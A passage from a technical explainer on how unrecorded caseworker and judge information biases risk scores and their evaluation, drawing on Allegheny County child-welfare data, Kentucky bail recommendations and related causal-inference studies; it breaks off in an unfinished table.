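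The lower accuracy does not show that the workers knew nothing, either. The outcomes in the comparison depended partly on the workers' decisions, because a court rarely removes a child whose family the county has not investigated. Workers also told Cheng and colleagues that they were trying to judge immediate safety, and that removal within two years was a poor measure of it.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses an invented case to show how an expert can be less accurate than a model and still have information the model lacks. An outcome depends equally on X and U. The model has only X but uses it perfectly. The expert has both but notices only whether each is high or low, and is not very consistent. For some distributions of X and U, the model is much more accurate, but the expert's judgement still contains information about U that no model using only X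 could supply.

The worker's judgement therefore adds information rather than noise if it is related to the outcome among cases with the same X. Overall accuracy combines this relationship with how well the worker uses X, which software does well.

If the sceptic is right that workers add only noise, unconfoundedness holds, because noise distributes investigations like a lottery. Bias is a bigger problem. The Douglas County teams repeatedly doubted what young children said. If reports that rest on a young child's word are in fact more serious, those doubts would leave some of the most endangered families uninvestigated, and investigation would look more protective than it is. Workers who use unrecorded information well also confound the comparison, but they make investigation look less protective than it is.

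The best sign that Allegheny screeners recognise danger is what happened to the families they screened in. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score from 11 to 15, the county opened a case for services in more than half of those with understated scores and in 15% of the others. However, the screeners may have spotted these families in the files, as explained above, and the agency's own staff decided which cases to open. Families that the county screened out have no comparable outcome.

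### Why the records cannot settle it

An agency's data show how common each X is, how often caseworkers investigate at each X, and how often harm follows each decision at each X. Unconfoundedness is a claim about something else. For the outcome without investigation, it requires that

P(Y(0) = 1 | X, D = 1) = P(Y(0) = 1 | X, D = 0).

Unconfoundedness is the assumption that, among families with the same recorded information, those the county investigated would have had the same outcomes on average, if left alone, as those it did not investigate. The records show what happened to the families left alone, but not what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation. The records therefore can't be used to test the assumption, because a statistical test looks for data that an assumption makes unlikely, and unconfoundedness on its own makes no data unlikely.

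In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) proved a related result about expertise. They call an action expertly targeted if it improves the outcome, the worker chose it because of information the algorithm lacks, and it works better because of what that information revealed. They then constructed two causal models that generate exactly the same data on actions and outcomes, although only one satisfies the definition, so no analysis of those data could tell an expert from a non-expert.

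In the example of the thousand calls, the screeners expertly targeted their investigations at the calls with danger signs, but harmful visits assigned at random could have produced the same records.

To get further, the analyst needs something the table does not contain, such as a record of part of U or an assumption about how decisions affect outcomes.

### A test that swaps judgements

Testing whether people know anything beyond X is much easier when their judgement cannot change the outcome. A doctor's opinion about whether a lump is cancerous, for example, does not affect whether it is. Alur and colleagues assume that judgements cannot change outcomes in their test.

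Write Ŷ for a person's prediction of Y. If the person adds nothing to X, then Y ⫫ Ŷ | X, which means that among cases with the same X, the ones the person thought dangerous turn out no worse than the rest. It should then make no difference which of two matching cases received which prediction. The test checks this as follows:

1. Pair up cases that have the same X, or as nearly the same as possible.
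2. Measure how wrong the person's predictions were, for instance by counting mistakes.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, and if it lands heads, exchange the two predictions. Then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times, starting from the original data each time.
5. Work out how often the shuffled data contain fewer mistakes than the real data, settling ties by a coin toss. If this hardly ever happens, the person probably knew something that X does not contain.

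With yes-or-no predictions, only pairs in which both the predictions and the outcomes differ matter. Suppose there are 20 such pairs, and the doctor picked the sicker patient in 16 of them. Randomly swapping the predictions within each pair would do at least that well only about six times in 1,000.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency-room patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. X was the nine inputs to a standard risk score, Ŷ was the doctor's decision whether to admit the patient, and Y was whether the patient, in hindsight, should have been in hospital. The score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test still gave strong evidence that the doctors' decisions contained information that the nine inputs did not. This supports the third premise more clearly than any evidence from the hotlines. However, it concerns medicine, and some of the doctors'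 extra information may have been in the rest of the patient's chart, where an analyst with access could adjust for it.

Imperfect matching is another weakness. Few patients match exactly when X has many variables, and small differences in X within a pair can pass for private knowledge. Alur and colleagues prove that the chance of a false alarm is at most

α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1),

where α is the chosen significance level, L the number of pairs and K the number of shuffled data sets. The quantity ε is zero if every pair matches exactly, and otherwise measures how far the worst pair departs from a fair coin toss. With ε = 0.001 and 100 pairs, the middle term adds almost ten percentage points. Fewer pairs would lower it, but they would also make real knowledge harder to detect.

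For a child-abuse hotline, the more serious problem is that the decision to investigate is supposed to change the outcome. Suppose an analyst tests for caseworkers' expertise by treating each investigation as a prediction of harm. If the county chose cases at random and the visits themselves caused harm, the test would, with enough data, wrongly find expertise in those choices.

The test can also miss real expertise. If visits in the thousand-call example had cut the risk in the calls with danger signs to about 8.5% instead of 20%, harm would follow about 7.4% of investigated calls, the same as for the other calls. The test would find no relationship, even though the screeners were using what they heard and the visits were preventing harm. The faithfulness assumption rules out an exact balance, but a well-run agency could come close to one, because sending effective help to the most endangered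 families brings the two rates closer together. In a modest sample, that could be enough to hide the relationship.

Schechtman and colleagues show that, in these conditions, if actions and outcomes are related given X, the action changes the outcome for somebody, the worker is using information from outside X, or both. Under faithfulness, expert targeting always produces such a relationship, so the test can show where expertise might be present but cannot confirm it.

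Schechtman and colleagues tried this at Georgia State University, where a trial had given 520 of 1,037 students intensive advising, supported by software that flagged students at risk. Five advisers logged 5,269 meetings and recorded which of 20 kinds of help they gave. The researchers tested whether each kind of help was related to students' later grades and to whether they stayed enrolled, after accounting for their administrative data. Five kinds passed at the 5% significance level, and from this they estimate that about two in three of the advisers' interventions were plausibly expertly targeted. They prove that this figure includes any advice that would have helped every student equally, so it is closer to a ceiling than to a best guess. Chance alone would also be expected to produce about one pass in every 20 tests at that significance level.

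The trial found that advised students were 7 percentage points more likely to have graduated after six years, but that is the effect of the whole programme, including the software. The advisers' 1,888 written comments are better evidence of what they knew. One student had a medical condition that made long walks difficult, so the adviser put together a timetable of classes in nearby buildings. Others had money troubles or problems at home that the administrative data did not show. When help is associated with worse results, the help may be doing harm, or advisers may have found the students in most trouble. A note about a family emergency is evidence for the second explanation.

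### Where workers nearly always agree

Analysts can also learn something from how predictable the decisions are. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* relies on cases in which X nearly fixes the decision, and there the error in the estimate for the common decision has a simple limit. If caseworkers investigate a share e of the cases with a given X, then

P(Y(0) = 1 | X) − P(Y(0) = 1 | X, D = 0) = e × [P(Y(0) = 1 | X, D = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1 | X, D = 0)].

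The left side is the error from assuming that the uninvestigated cases represent all cases. The bracket lies between −1 and 1, so the error cannot be larger than e. If caseworkers screen out 98% of one kind of call, the estimate of harm without investigation is wrong by at most 2 percentage points, however much the screeners know. The corresponding limit for harm with investigation is 98 points, which is too large to be useful.

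If the analyst sorts Allegheny referrals by displayed score alone, few fall into groups in which workers nearly always make the same decision. Cheng and Chouldechova report that screen-in rates mostly lie between 20% and 80% across the scores. At the bottom of the range of corrected scores, however, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers screened in only a very small share of referrals. For these referrals, the records are probably almost enough to estimate what happens without an investigation. Describing the cases in more detail might identify more of them.

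Workers who agree can still be wrong, since they may share a mistaken belief or follow the same office rule. They also tend to agree when the choice is least in doubt. An agency most needs to know whether investigating helps in the cases its workers find difficult. Decisions vary most in those cases, and what a screener heard on the phone can affect the decision most.

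## What the missing information does to the risk score

Developers train a risk score on past cases, all of which caseworkers decided. Information the workers heard but didn't record can therefore distort both the score and any later estimate of what investigations achieve.

### Learning from the calls that workers left alone

A screener deciding whether to investigate would like to know E[Y(0) | X], the chance of harm if the county does nothing. A developer cannot train a model on this directly, because nobody observes Y(0) for the families the county investigated.

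The simplest shortcut is to train a model on every past case to predict the outcome. The model estimates E[Y | X], the rate of harm under the mixture of decisions that workers made. If investigations protected some children, families like theirs will look safer than they would be without an investigation. The usual correction is to train only on the uninvestigated families, which gives E[Y | D = 0, X]. Under unconfoundedness and overlap, this equals E[Y(0) | X].

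AI models that write code for analysts often leave out this correction. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to build predictive models for child welfare, health care and employment. When the request gave no hint about past decisions, none of the child-welfare answers from the first six models tested used a suitable method, compared with 23% of the answers from five newer models. In 57% of the newer models' answers, the model explained that past decisions had affected the outcomes but did not correct for this in the code. Requests that spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure raised the success rate to 99–100%.

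When unconfoundedness fails, even the corrected code gives a wrong answer, and sometimes a worse one than the shortcut. In the example of the thousand calls with identical records, 14% of the children would come to harm if the county investigated nobody. The shortcut, a model trained on all the calls, would put the risk at 9.2%. The corrected model, trained only on the uninvestigated calls, would put it at 7.4%. That is the rate of harm after calls that a worker has heard and decided not to investigate, but the agency shows the score to workers who have not yet decided.

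### The size and direction of the error

Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova derive a formula for this error. Let V be the information the score uses, and let Z be a further factor that influenced the workers, such as a danger sign the caller mentioned. Suppose that decisions are unconfounded among calls that match on both V and Z, and write m(v, z) for E[Y(0) | V = v, Z = z], the risk without an investigation. Splitting each average by the values of Z gives

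E[Y | V = v, D = 0] = Σ m(v, z) × P(Z = z | V = v, D = 0)

E[Y(0) | V = v] = Σ m(v, z) × P(Z = z | V = v),

where Σ adds up over the values of Z. The upper line is what the model estimates and the lower line is what the screener needs. Both average the same risks, but the upper line weights them by how common each value of Z is among uninvestigated calls, and the lower line by how common it is among all calls. The error is the difference:

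b(v) = Σ m(v, z) × [P(Z = z | V = v, D = 0) − P(Z = z | V = v)].

In the thousand calls, the danger sign appears in 5.3% of the uninvestigated calls and 20% of all calls, and it raises the risk from 5% to 50%. The error is therefore (0.053 − 0.20) × 0.45, or −6.6 percentage points, the gap between 7.4% and 14%. The formula doesn't include the effect of investigating, so the error would be the same if investigations did not change the risk.

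Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova also prove that the score understates risk whenever workers, among calls with the same V, were likelier to investigate the children who would otherwise have come to harm. The proof uses Bayes' rule, which gives

P(Y(0) = 1 | V, D = 0) = P(Y(0) = 1 | V) × P(D = 0 | V, Y(0) = 1) / P(D = 0 | V).

In the example, workers left alone 76% of all the children but only 40% of those who would come to harm if left alone. The score is therefore 14% × 0.40 / 0.76 = 7.4%. If the workers had investigated every child in danger, there would be no harm among the uninvestigated calls, and the model's risk score would be zero.

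The score understates risk most for the kinds of call in which workers relied most on what they heard. This matters because screeners mostly use scores to compare families; an agency might not mind if every score were too low by the same amount. Suppose a second kind of call carries a steady 10% risk and never involves a hidden danger sign. The model would estimate its risk correctly and rank it above the first kind, whose true risk is 14%. If screeners then came to trust the score more than what they heard on the call, they would miss children whom earlier screeners caught.

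The Allegheny tool is trained on the opposite group, the children whose referrals were investigated. To build the second version, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services took 82,211 records of children named in referrals between April 2010 and July 2014 and kept the 45,801 in which the county had investigated. The model predicts removal from home, so it estimates E[Y | V, D = 1]. The same formula applies with D = 1 in place of D = 0, but the error probably has the opposite sign. If workers investigated the more worrying families within each kind of call, the score overstates the chance of removal for a typical family with that kind of call, just as the 15% harm rate among the investigated calls in the example overstates the true 8%.

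### Information that the score cannot use

The formula holds whether or not anyone recorded Z. If the historical data include Z but it is unavailable when the score is used, a developer can remove the error. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova call this runtime confounding. Formally, Y(d) ⫫ D | V, Z holds in the training data, but Y(d) ⫫ D | V does not.

Besides the recorded calls that Allegheny's software could not process in time, they give two other examples. Workers may have taken race into account, and an agency may have legal or ethical reasons to leave race out of a score. A university may want a formula simple enough for advisers to follow, which rules out using the text of their meetings with students. Agencies can also change what they include in V. The first Allegheny model did not use the type of allegation, but the second did.

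A medical chatbot may be trained on full clinical records but given only a patient's own description of the symptoms when it is used. *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar error formula for treatment effects in that setting.

Developers often delete Z from the training data because the score cannot use it anyway, and this brings the full error back. Guessing Z from V when the call comes in does not help either, because the guess adds no information beyond V.

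### Training in two stages

The remedy is to use Z during training and then average it out. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova's simpler version, the plug-in method, estimates the risk without an investigation as follows:

1. Take the uninvestigated calls and fit a model that predicts harm from both V and Z.
2. Use that model to predict the risk without an investigation for every call, including the investigated ones.
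3. Fit a second model that predicts the results of step 2 from V alone, and use this second model as the score.

With the danger sign recorded, step 2 assigns a risk of 50% to 200 of the thousand calls and 5% to the other 800. The average is 14%, as it should be.

Any mistake in the first model passes straight into the score. The doubly robust method guards against this with an extra model that estimates π(v, z), the chance that workers left a call of that kind alone. Step 3 then predicts a corrected value,

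m̂(V, Z) + [1{D = 0} / π̂(V, Z)] × [Y − m̂(V, Z)],

where the hats mark estimates and 1{D = 0} equals 1 for an uninvestigated call and 0 for an investigated one. For investigated calls, the value is simply the first model's prediction. For the others, the method adds the prediction's error, scaled up to represent similar calls that workers investigated.

Suppose the first model wrongly puts the risk in the danger-sign calls at 30%. It then predicts harm in 12 of the 40 such calls that workers left alone, but 20 ended in harm. Workers left only one in five alone, so each of the 40 represents five calls, and the shortfall of 8 becomes 40 across all 200 calls. This adds 20 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the correct 50%. If the first model is right and π̂ is wrong, the prediction errors average out to zero, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate.

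In general, the extra error from imperfect first-stage models depends on the product of the errors in m̂ and π̂, so it is small if either model is accurate. The proof requires the developer to fit the stages on separate parts of the data.

Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova compared these methods with the standard one, which trains on V alone among cases that received the decision in question. In simulations, they let the score use 400 of 500 variables, and 20 of the withheld variables affected both decision and outcome. They also tested the methods on over 30,000 Allegheny calls, to predict whether a family would be offered services if the county investigated. In that test, V was the administrative data, and Z was race and the allegations in the call.

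| Method | Simulation | Simulation, oversimplified final model | Allegheny calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.64 | 35.52 | 0.290 |
| Plug-in | 12.32 | 32.09 | 0.249 |
| Doubly robust | 11.10 | 31.33 | 0.248 |

The figures are average squared errors, so lower is better, though the simulated outcomes are on a different scale from the Allegheny ones. In the basic simulation, the doubly robust method cut the error by a third. When the final model was too simple for the data, it cut the error by only about 12%. Coston and colleagues also report that every method made its largest errors on the riskiest cases, and that the two-stage methods still understated risk where their predictions were high. The standard method did best when there was little confounding and the type of model was very flexible, because the two-stage methods have more to estimate.

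The Allegheny result is less impressive than it looks. Because the outcome is yes or no, predicting a 50% chance for every call would give a mean squared error of 0.25. The standard method's error was higher than that, and the two-stage methods' errors were only slightly lower.

The test also assumes unconfoundedness, so it can't be used to check whether unconfoundedness holds. Nobody knows which of the uninvestigated families the county would have offered services, so Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova estimated the errors for those families from V and Z, again with a doubly robust formula. These estimates are valid only if race, the allegations and the administrative data together capture everything that influenced both the screening decision and the offer of services. If screeners also responded to a caller's tone, and tone predicted which families would be offered services, the 0.290 and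 the 0.248 are both estimates of the wrong quantity. In simulations where unconfoundedness held, the evaluation procedure picked the best method in 81% of runs.

### Accuracy and fairness tests with the same fault

An agency usually checks a score against past outcomes before using it. In the thousand calls, a check on the uninvestigated families would find harm in 7.4% of cases. A score of 7.4% would therefore look accurate, and a score of 14%, the true risk, would look almost twice as high as it should be.

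Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, show how much the choice of check can matter. They trained two models on more than 30,000 Allegheny calls to predict whether someone would report the family again within six months. One model learned from all the calls and the other only from the screened-out calls. They then evaluated both models in three ways:

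- Against the recorded outcomes of all calls, the model trained on all calls looked better.
- On the screened-out calls alone, the two models looked about equally good.
- When a doubly robust formula estimated what would have happened to every family without an investigation, the model trained on screened-out calls was better, and the other understated risk.

The third evaluation assumes unconfoundedness. Coston, Mishler and colleagues argue that this may be reasonable because their data contain most of what screeners use, including the screeners' own ratings of risk and danger. As a further check, they looked at children whom a court later removed from home. If the county had investigated the half of calls with the highest scores, the model trained on all calls would have missed nearly half of these children, and the other model would have missed 27%. This is good evidence against training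 on all calls, but it is less informative about unrecorded information, because removals happen almost entirely among families that screeners had already chosen to investigate.

The county has checked its score against hospital records, which cover children whether or not anyone investigated. In its data, the odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after other referrals. Using hospital records avoids the selective labels problem, but the records still include only injuries that happened under the decisions workers made. If investigations prevented some injuries among high-scoring children, the check understates the danger those children would have faced without an investigation.

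Tests of fairness can go wrong in the same way. Coston, Mishler and colleagues imagine a model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Only boys can attend the tutoring, and every tutored boy passes. Judged by the exam results, the model has false positives among boys and none among girls, although all its predictions of who would fail without a tutor were correct.

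Coston, Mishler and colleagues also simulated two groups with the same risk if untreated. The treatment was very effective, and 71% of one group received it, compared with 40% of the other. A score trained to predict the untreated risk was equally accurate for both groups. The researchers then applied a standard fairness adjustment, which equalised the error rates as measured by recorded outcomes. Before the adjustment, among people who would have come to harm without treatment, the score fell short of 1 by an average of 0.50 in both groups. Afterwards, the average shortfall was 0.58 in the group that received more treatment and 0.64 in the group that received less, so the adjustment made the score understate risk most for the people who were already getting less help.

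Equal error rates on recorded outcomes imply equal error rates on Y(0) only if several quantities happen to balance. This is a proven result, and it holds even when there are unobserved confounders. But an agency that wants to measure the error rates on Y(0) again has to assume unconfoundedness, and if workers notice hidden danger more reliably in one racial group than in another, the measured gap will be wrong.

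### Retraining on decisions that the score influenced

Allegheny's second model learned from decisions that predate the tool. The referrals in its training data ended in 2014, and the county followed the children until July 2016, a month before the first version went live. But an agency that keeps its score up to date will eventually have to train on decisions that an earlier score influenced.

The earlier score can then become a confounder itself if data sources change and the new model lacks some of the information that went into it. The second Allegheny model dropped public-benefit records and most of the behavioural-health fields that the first had used. If the county had trained the second model on referrals from 2017, the screeners' decisions in that data would have been influenced by a score that depended partly on information missing from the new V. Keeping the old scores and treating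 them as part of Z would solve this.

A score that reduces harm can also distort the score that replaces it. Suppose that investigating lowers the risk of harm from 14% to 8% for one kind of call, and the score leads workers to investigate all such calls. A new model trained on all recorded outcomes would estimate their risk at 8% and might rank them below calls whose risk is 10% whether or not they are investigated. Workers who followed the new score would stop investigating the first kind of call, and its risk would return to 14%.

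Training only on uninvestigated calls avoids that cycle, but once staff trust the score, few high-scoring calls go uninvestigated. In those few, a supervisor overrode the score, perhaps because the caller said something reassuring, so training on them would make high-scoring families look safer than they are.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study the extreme case, in which the score alone determines the decision. They prove that retraining only on accepted cases can take a model as far from the right answer as its settings allow, even if the population never changes. Their example can be read as a lender whose applicants would all repay. The model has one setting, and turning it up raises the predicted chance of repayment for a small group and lowers it by the same amount for everyone else. The lender accepts only the small group,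 all of whom repay, so retraining turns the setting up to its maximum. The model then gives its lowest possible score to the other 90% of applicants, who would also have repaid.

When Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 400 rounds of lending, a doubly robust method failed, probably because a strict cut-off leaves no overlap between accepted and rejected applicants. Their own method assumes the worst about rejected applicants within set limits, and its results stayed close to those of a model that had everyone's outcomes. It requires knowing how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants, which data on accepted applicants alone cannot show.

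### When nobody recorded the information

Every correction described here, in training or evaluation, requires the historical data to include the confounding factor. If no field captures the danger sign in the thousand calls, the first stage of the plug-in method cannot tell the calls apart and estimates a 7.4% risk for all of them. The second stage averages these identical values and returns 7.4%. The doubly robust method estimates that workers left 76% of the calls alone and gives all of those calls the same weight. Its corrections add up to zero, so it also returns 7.4%.

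The error formula still holds with U in place of Z, but the developer cannot use it to calculate the error. The data contain neither the risk at each value of U nor the shares of investigated and uninvestigated calls with that value.

Missing information also distorts estimates of uncertainty, so they do not reveal the problem. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues, 2026) extends the two-stage approach to prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the outcome in, say, 90% of cases. In the paper's simulations, a method that ignored the withheld factors produced ranges that contained the outcome too often or too rarely, depending on how it built them, and a larger sample did not fix this. The paper's own method reached about 90% because the withheld factors were in its training data. Barnatchez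 and colleagues warn that their method may fail if some confounder was never measured.

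## Which effects of a tool need the assumption

An agency that asks whether its risk score works could be asking whether investigating families protects children, whether children fare better when screeners see the score, whether children would fare better if the software decided alone, or whether a different score or label would help the same screeners do better. Unrecorded information threatens some of these answers much more than others.

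Let D₁ be the decision a screener would make on a case after seeing the score, and D₀ the decision they would make without it. Let g(X) be the decision made by a rule that uses only the records, and r(X) a new piece of advice, such as a redesigned score or label. As before, h is the screener's judgement.

| Question | Quantity | Must D be unconfounded? | What else the answer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
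| Does investigating help? | E[Y(1) − Y(0)] | Yes | Both decisions occur at every X |
| Does showing the score help? | E[Y(D₁) − Y(D₀)] | No | Access to the score is as good as random |
| What would the algorithm achieve alone? | E[Y(g(X))] | Yes | At every X, workers sometimes decide as the rule would |
| What would new advice to the same workers achieve? | E[Y(h(X, r(X), U))] | Usually, unless the agency tries out the advice at random | A model of how workers respond |

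### Showing the score

Suppose the score display breaks down on half of all shifts, for reasons that have nothing to do with the calls. Write A = 1 for a call that a screener takes with the score in view and A = 0 for a call without it. Then

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = E[Y(D₁) − Y(D₀)].

Each group contains every family reported on its shifts, whether or not the county investigated. Screeners still act on what callers say, but callers mention danger signs equally often on both kinds of shift, so U cannot explain a difference in harm between the groups.

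In the example of the thousand calls, 92 children came to harm when screeners worked without the score. Suppose that on 1,000 similar calls with the score in view, screeners investigate all 200 calls with danger signs, where they had caught 160 before, and 80 of the other calls, as before. Now 80 children come to harm, and comparing the shifts with and without the score correctly shows that it prevented 12 cases. An analyst who looked only at the shifts with the score would find harm in 15.7% of investigated families and 5% of uninvestigated ones, and might wrongly conclude that investigations are dangerous.

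A correct estimate of a tool's effect applies only to that tool, used by one group of workers, compared with what they would otherwise have done. Liu and colleagues point out that the alternative to a predictive model is often a manual system of priority categories, so the same score could look useful at one agency and useless at another. They also mention a large pilot in which researchers randomised caseworkers' access to a tool that suggested job programmes for unemployed people, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. A tool that nobody follows has no effect, even if its suggestions are good.

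Two mistakes can bias the comparison even when access is random. The first is comparing workers who chose to look at the score with those who did not, since workers may look more often when a call worries them. The second is measuring harm only through the agency's own files. If the score leads to more investigations, investigators will find more harm, and the score will seem to have caused that harm.

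### Why the score cannot be treated as the cause

Most agencies switch a tool on for everyone at once, so an analyst with ordinary records might treat the score itself as the cause. Overlap fails if the analyst compares families that scored 18 with families that scored 12 and adjusts for X, because families with the same X always have the same score.

Adjusting for only part of X would make the comparison possible again, but the families would then differ in the histories that produced their scores. Screeners can read much of that history themselves, so they would probably investigate the families scoring 18 more often even without seeing the scores.

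Analysts therefore need cases with similar records in which workers received different advice. They can look for such cases before and after the advice began, or above and below a threshold in the score. A study of bail in Kentucky used both approaches.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. This before-and-after comparison measures the tool's effect only if nothing else that affects bail changed at the same time, including the kinds of people police arrest.

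*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes Kentucky's House Bill 463 as a law of about 150 pages and 110 sections. Among its many changes, it directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so judges may have seen a different mix of defendants afterwards.

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed, so the risk score was not new either. By the spring of 2011, court officers were interviewing each defendant, adding up points for factors such as missed court dates, and describing the case to a judge by phone. A total of 0 to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the level but not the points, and usually decided within minutes.

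From June 2011, the law recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. It also required officers to report the risk level, which had been optional. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright wanted to isolate the effect of the recommendation. The study uses about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 and leaves out the offences that the law moved from arrest to citation. Its first method, called difference-in-differences, compares two changes over time:

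effect = (change for low- and moderate-risk cases) − (change for high-risk cases).

High-risk defendants went through the same courts in the same months without a recommendation, so subtracting their change removes anything that affected both groups equally. In the group with the recommendation, the share released without money bail started at 31% and rose by 15 percentage points more than in the high-risk group. Treating this difference as an effect of the recommendation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. They changed in parallel before the law, but that evidence covers less than three months because Kentucky had changed its scoring method in March.

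The second method, regression discontinuity, measures the jump in outcomes at a threshold. A defendant with 13 points received the recommendation and one with 14 did not, although their risks were almost the same. The method assumes that everything else about the cases changes smoothly at the threshold. If that holds, unrecorded information does not bias the estimate, because whatever judges learn over the phone should be about as common at 13 points as at 14.

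After the law, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. But the label also changed from "moderate" to "high" at the cut-off, and the share of defendants with an earlier felony conviction rose from around 40% to 60%. Both differences existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in bail decisions from the later one.

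| Cut-off | Gap before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate/high (13 or 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low/moderate (5 or 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Some judges may not have heard the risk level before the law made officers report it. If so, the earlier gap understates the effect of the label, and the 6.2 points include part of that effect. The lower cut-off helps show how often this happened, because the label changes there but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases (7.9 / 9.9).

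The label's effect at the upper cut-off is then at most 6.5 / 0.80 = 8.1 percentage points, and a fifth of that, 1.6 points, could be included in the estimate. The recommendation's own effect is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Of defendants with a score of 14, 16% avoided money bail, so the increase is roughly 30–40%. The calculation assumes that judges who had not been hearing the levels would respond to them like those who had.

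Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Any judge could tell that they were low-risk, so the label gave no new information, yet release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Albright suggests that judges expected to take less of the blame for a defendant's later crime if they had followed the recommendation. The results fit that explanation, though court records can't show what judges were thinking.

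The study does not need to assume unconfounded decisions because its outcome is the decision itself. For the same reason, it can't show whether the people released came to court. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concluded that reforms of this kind in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges differed widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. The brief's conclusion about incarceration is compatible with the study's finding, since some of the people who avoided money bail might otherwise have paid it and gone home.

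### A score that appeared only in the morning

In a large county in the western United States, teams review reports of child maltreatment in morning and afternoon meetings. The county introduced a child-protection score in December 2021, but because of a technical limit, the software could display it only in the morning meetings. This came close to randomising who saw the score. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) used this to estimate the effect of access to the score, with about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child in one report.

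The planned estimate is another difference-in-differences, the change in morning decisions after the score arrived minus the change in afternoon decisions. It would allow for lasting differences between the meetings, such as the kinds of report that arrive overnight. But according to the paper's limitations section, unreliable timestamps made it impossible to tell morning from afternoon meetings throughout the period, which ruled out this design. Without knowing how morning and afternoon decisions differed before the score arrived, nobody can separate the score's effect from those existing differences.

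Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk families, had little effect on investigations of higher-risk ones, and had less effect over time. But in the raw figures after the score arrived, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%. The reported reduction therefore depends heavily on which cases the analysis includes and how it adjusts for differences between them. Estimating the effect of access does not require unconfounded decisions, but the study provides only weak evidence of that effect because access was not clearly as good as random.

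Teams with access to the score did not always use it, because the supervisor leading the meeting could choose whether to consult it. Teams investigated 46% of cases when they used the score and 39% when they did not. Supervisors may have looked it up more often for worrying reports, which could explain the difference.

The display also sorted the scores into five colour-coded bands from green to red, with no recommended action for any of them. Haim and Vaithianathan compared cases on either side of the four boundaries and mostly found no jump in decisions. Investigations, including formal ones, were more common just above the boundary between "high" and "very high". Unexpectedly, investigations were less common just above the lowest boundary. With so many comparisons, one or two odd results could easily occur by chance. Kentucky's explicit recommendation had a clearer effect than these colours,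 although the two settings differ in many other ways.

The paper also concludes that a policy based on the score would have predicted removals from home better than the teams' decisions did. Randomizing access to the score could not support this claim about an algorithm-only policy, because removals mostly follow investigations, which the teams had chosen using information the score lacked.

### Letting the algorithm decide

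The value of the current arrangement is easy to estimate if someone records every outcome, because it is just the average of Y. The value of an algorithm-only policy is harder. Jung and colleagues split it into two parts:

E[Y(g(X))] = P(g(X) = D) × E[Y(D) | g(X) = D] + P(g(X) ≠ D) × E[Y(1 − D) | g(X) ≠ D].

The analyst has to estimate outcomes only for cases where the rule and the worker disagree, because where they agree, the outcome of the rule's decision has already happened. The estimate usually comes from similar cases in which workers made the same decision as the rule.

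If the rule screened out all thousand calls, it would disagree with the workers on 240 of them. The analyst would expect about 18 cases of harm in those 240 calls, based on the 7.4% rate of harm among the uninvestigated families, but there would be 84.

Jung and colleagues also show that the effect of investigating any group of families can be calculated from the values of two rules, one that investigates only that group and one that investigates nobody. The effect is the first value minus the second, divided by the group's share of all families. Anyone who could evaluate every rule would therefore know the effect of investigating for every kind of family, so both questions depend on unconfounded decisions.

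Inverse-propensity weighting avoids modelling the outcomes. Let e(X) be the chance that workers investigate a case with records X, and q(X) the chance that the new policy would. For a strict threshold rule, q(X) is 0 or 1. The estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢYᵢ,

where wᵢ = q(Xᵢ) / e(Xᵢ) if the county investigated case i, and wᵢ = (1 − q(Xᵢ)) / (1 − e(Xᵢ)) if it did not.

If workers investigated a quarter of the cases with a given X and the new policy would investigate half, each investigated case counts double. Under unconfoundedness this weighting is correct, because the investigated cases are a fair sample of all cases with that X. Averaged over all cases with that X, the investigated ones then contribute q(X) × E[Y(1) | X], which is what investigated cases would contribute under the new policy.

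Suppose the county replaces its screeners with a lottery that investigates 24% of the thousand calls. The screeners also investigated 24%, so every weight is 0.24 / 0.24 or 0.76 / 0.76, which is 1. The estimate is therefore the recorded harm, 92 cases, and the lottery seems to cause no additional harm. But harm would follow 8% of the 240 investigated calls and 14% of the other 760, or about 126 cases. Screeners had been preventing the 34 extra cases by listening to callers.

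Changing the number of investigations makes the error worse in one respect, because the estimate moves in the wrong direction:

| Share investigated by lottery | Estimated harm | True harm |
|---|---|---|
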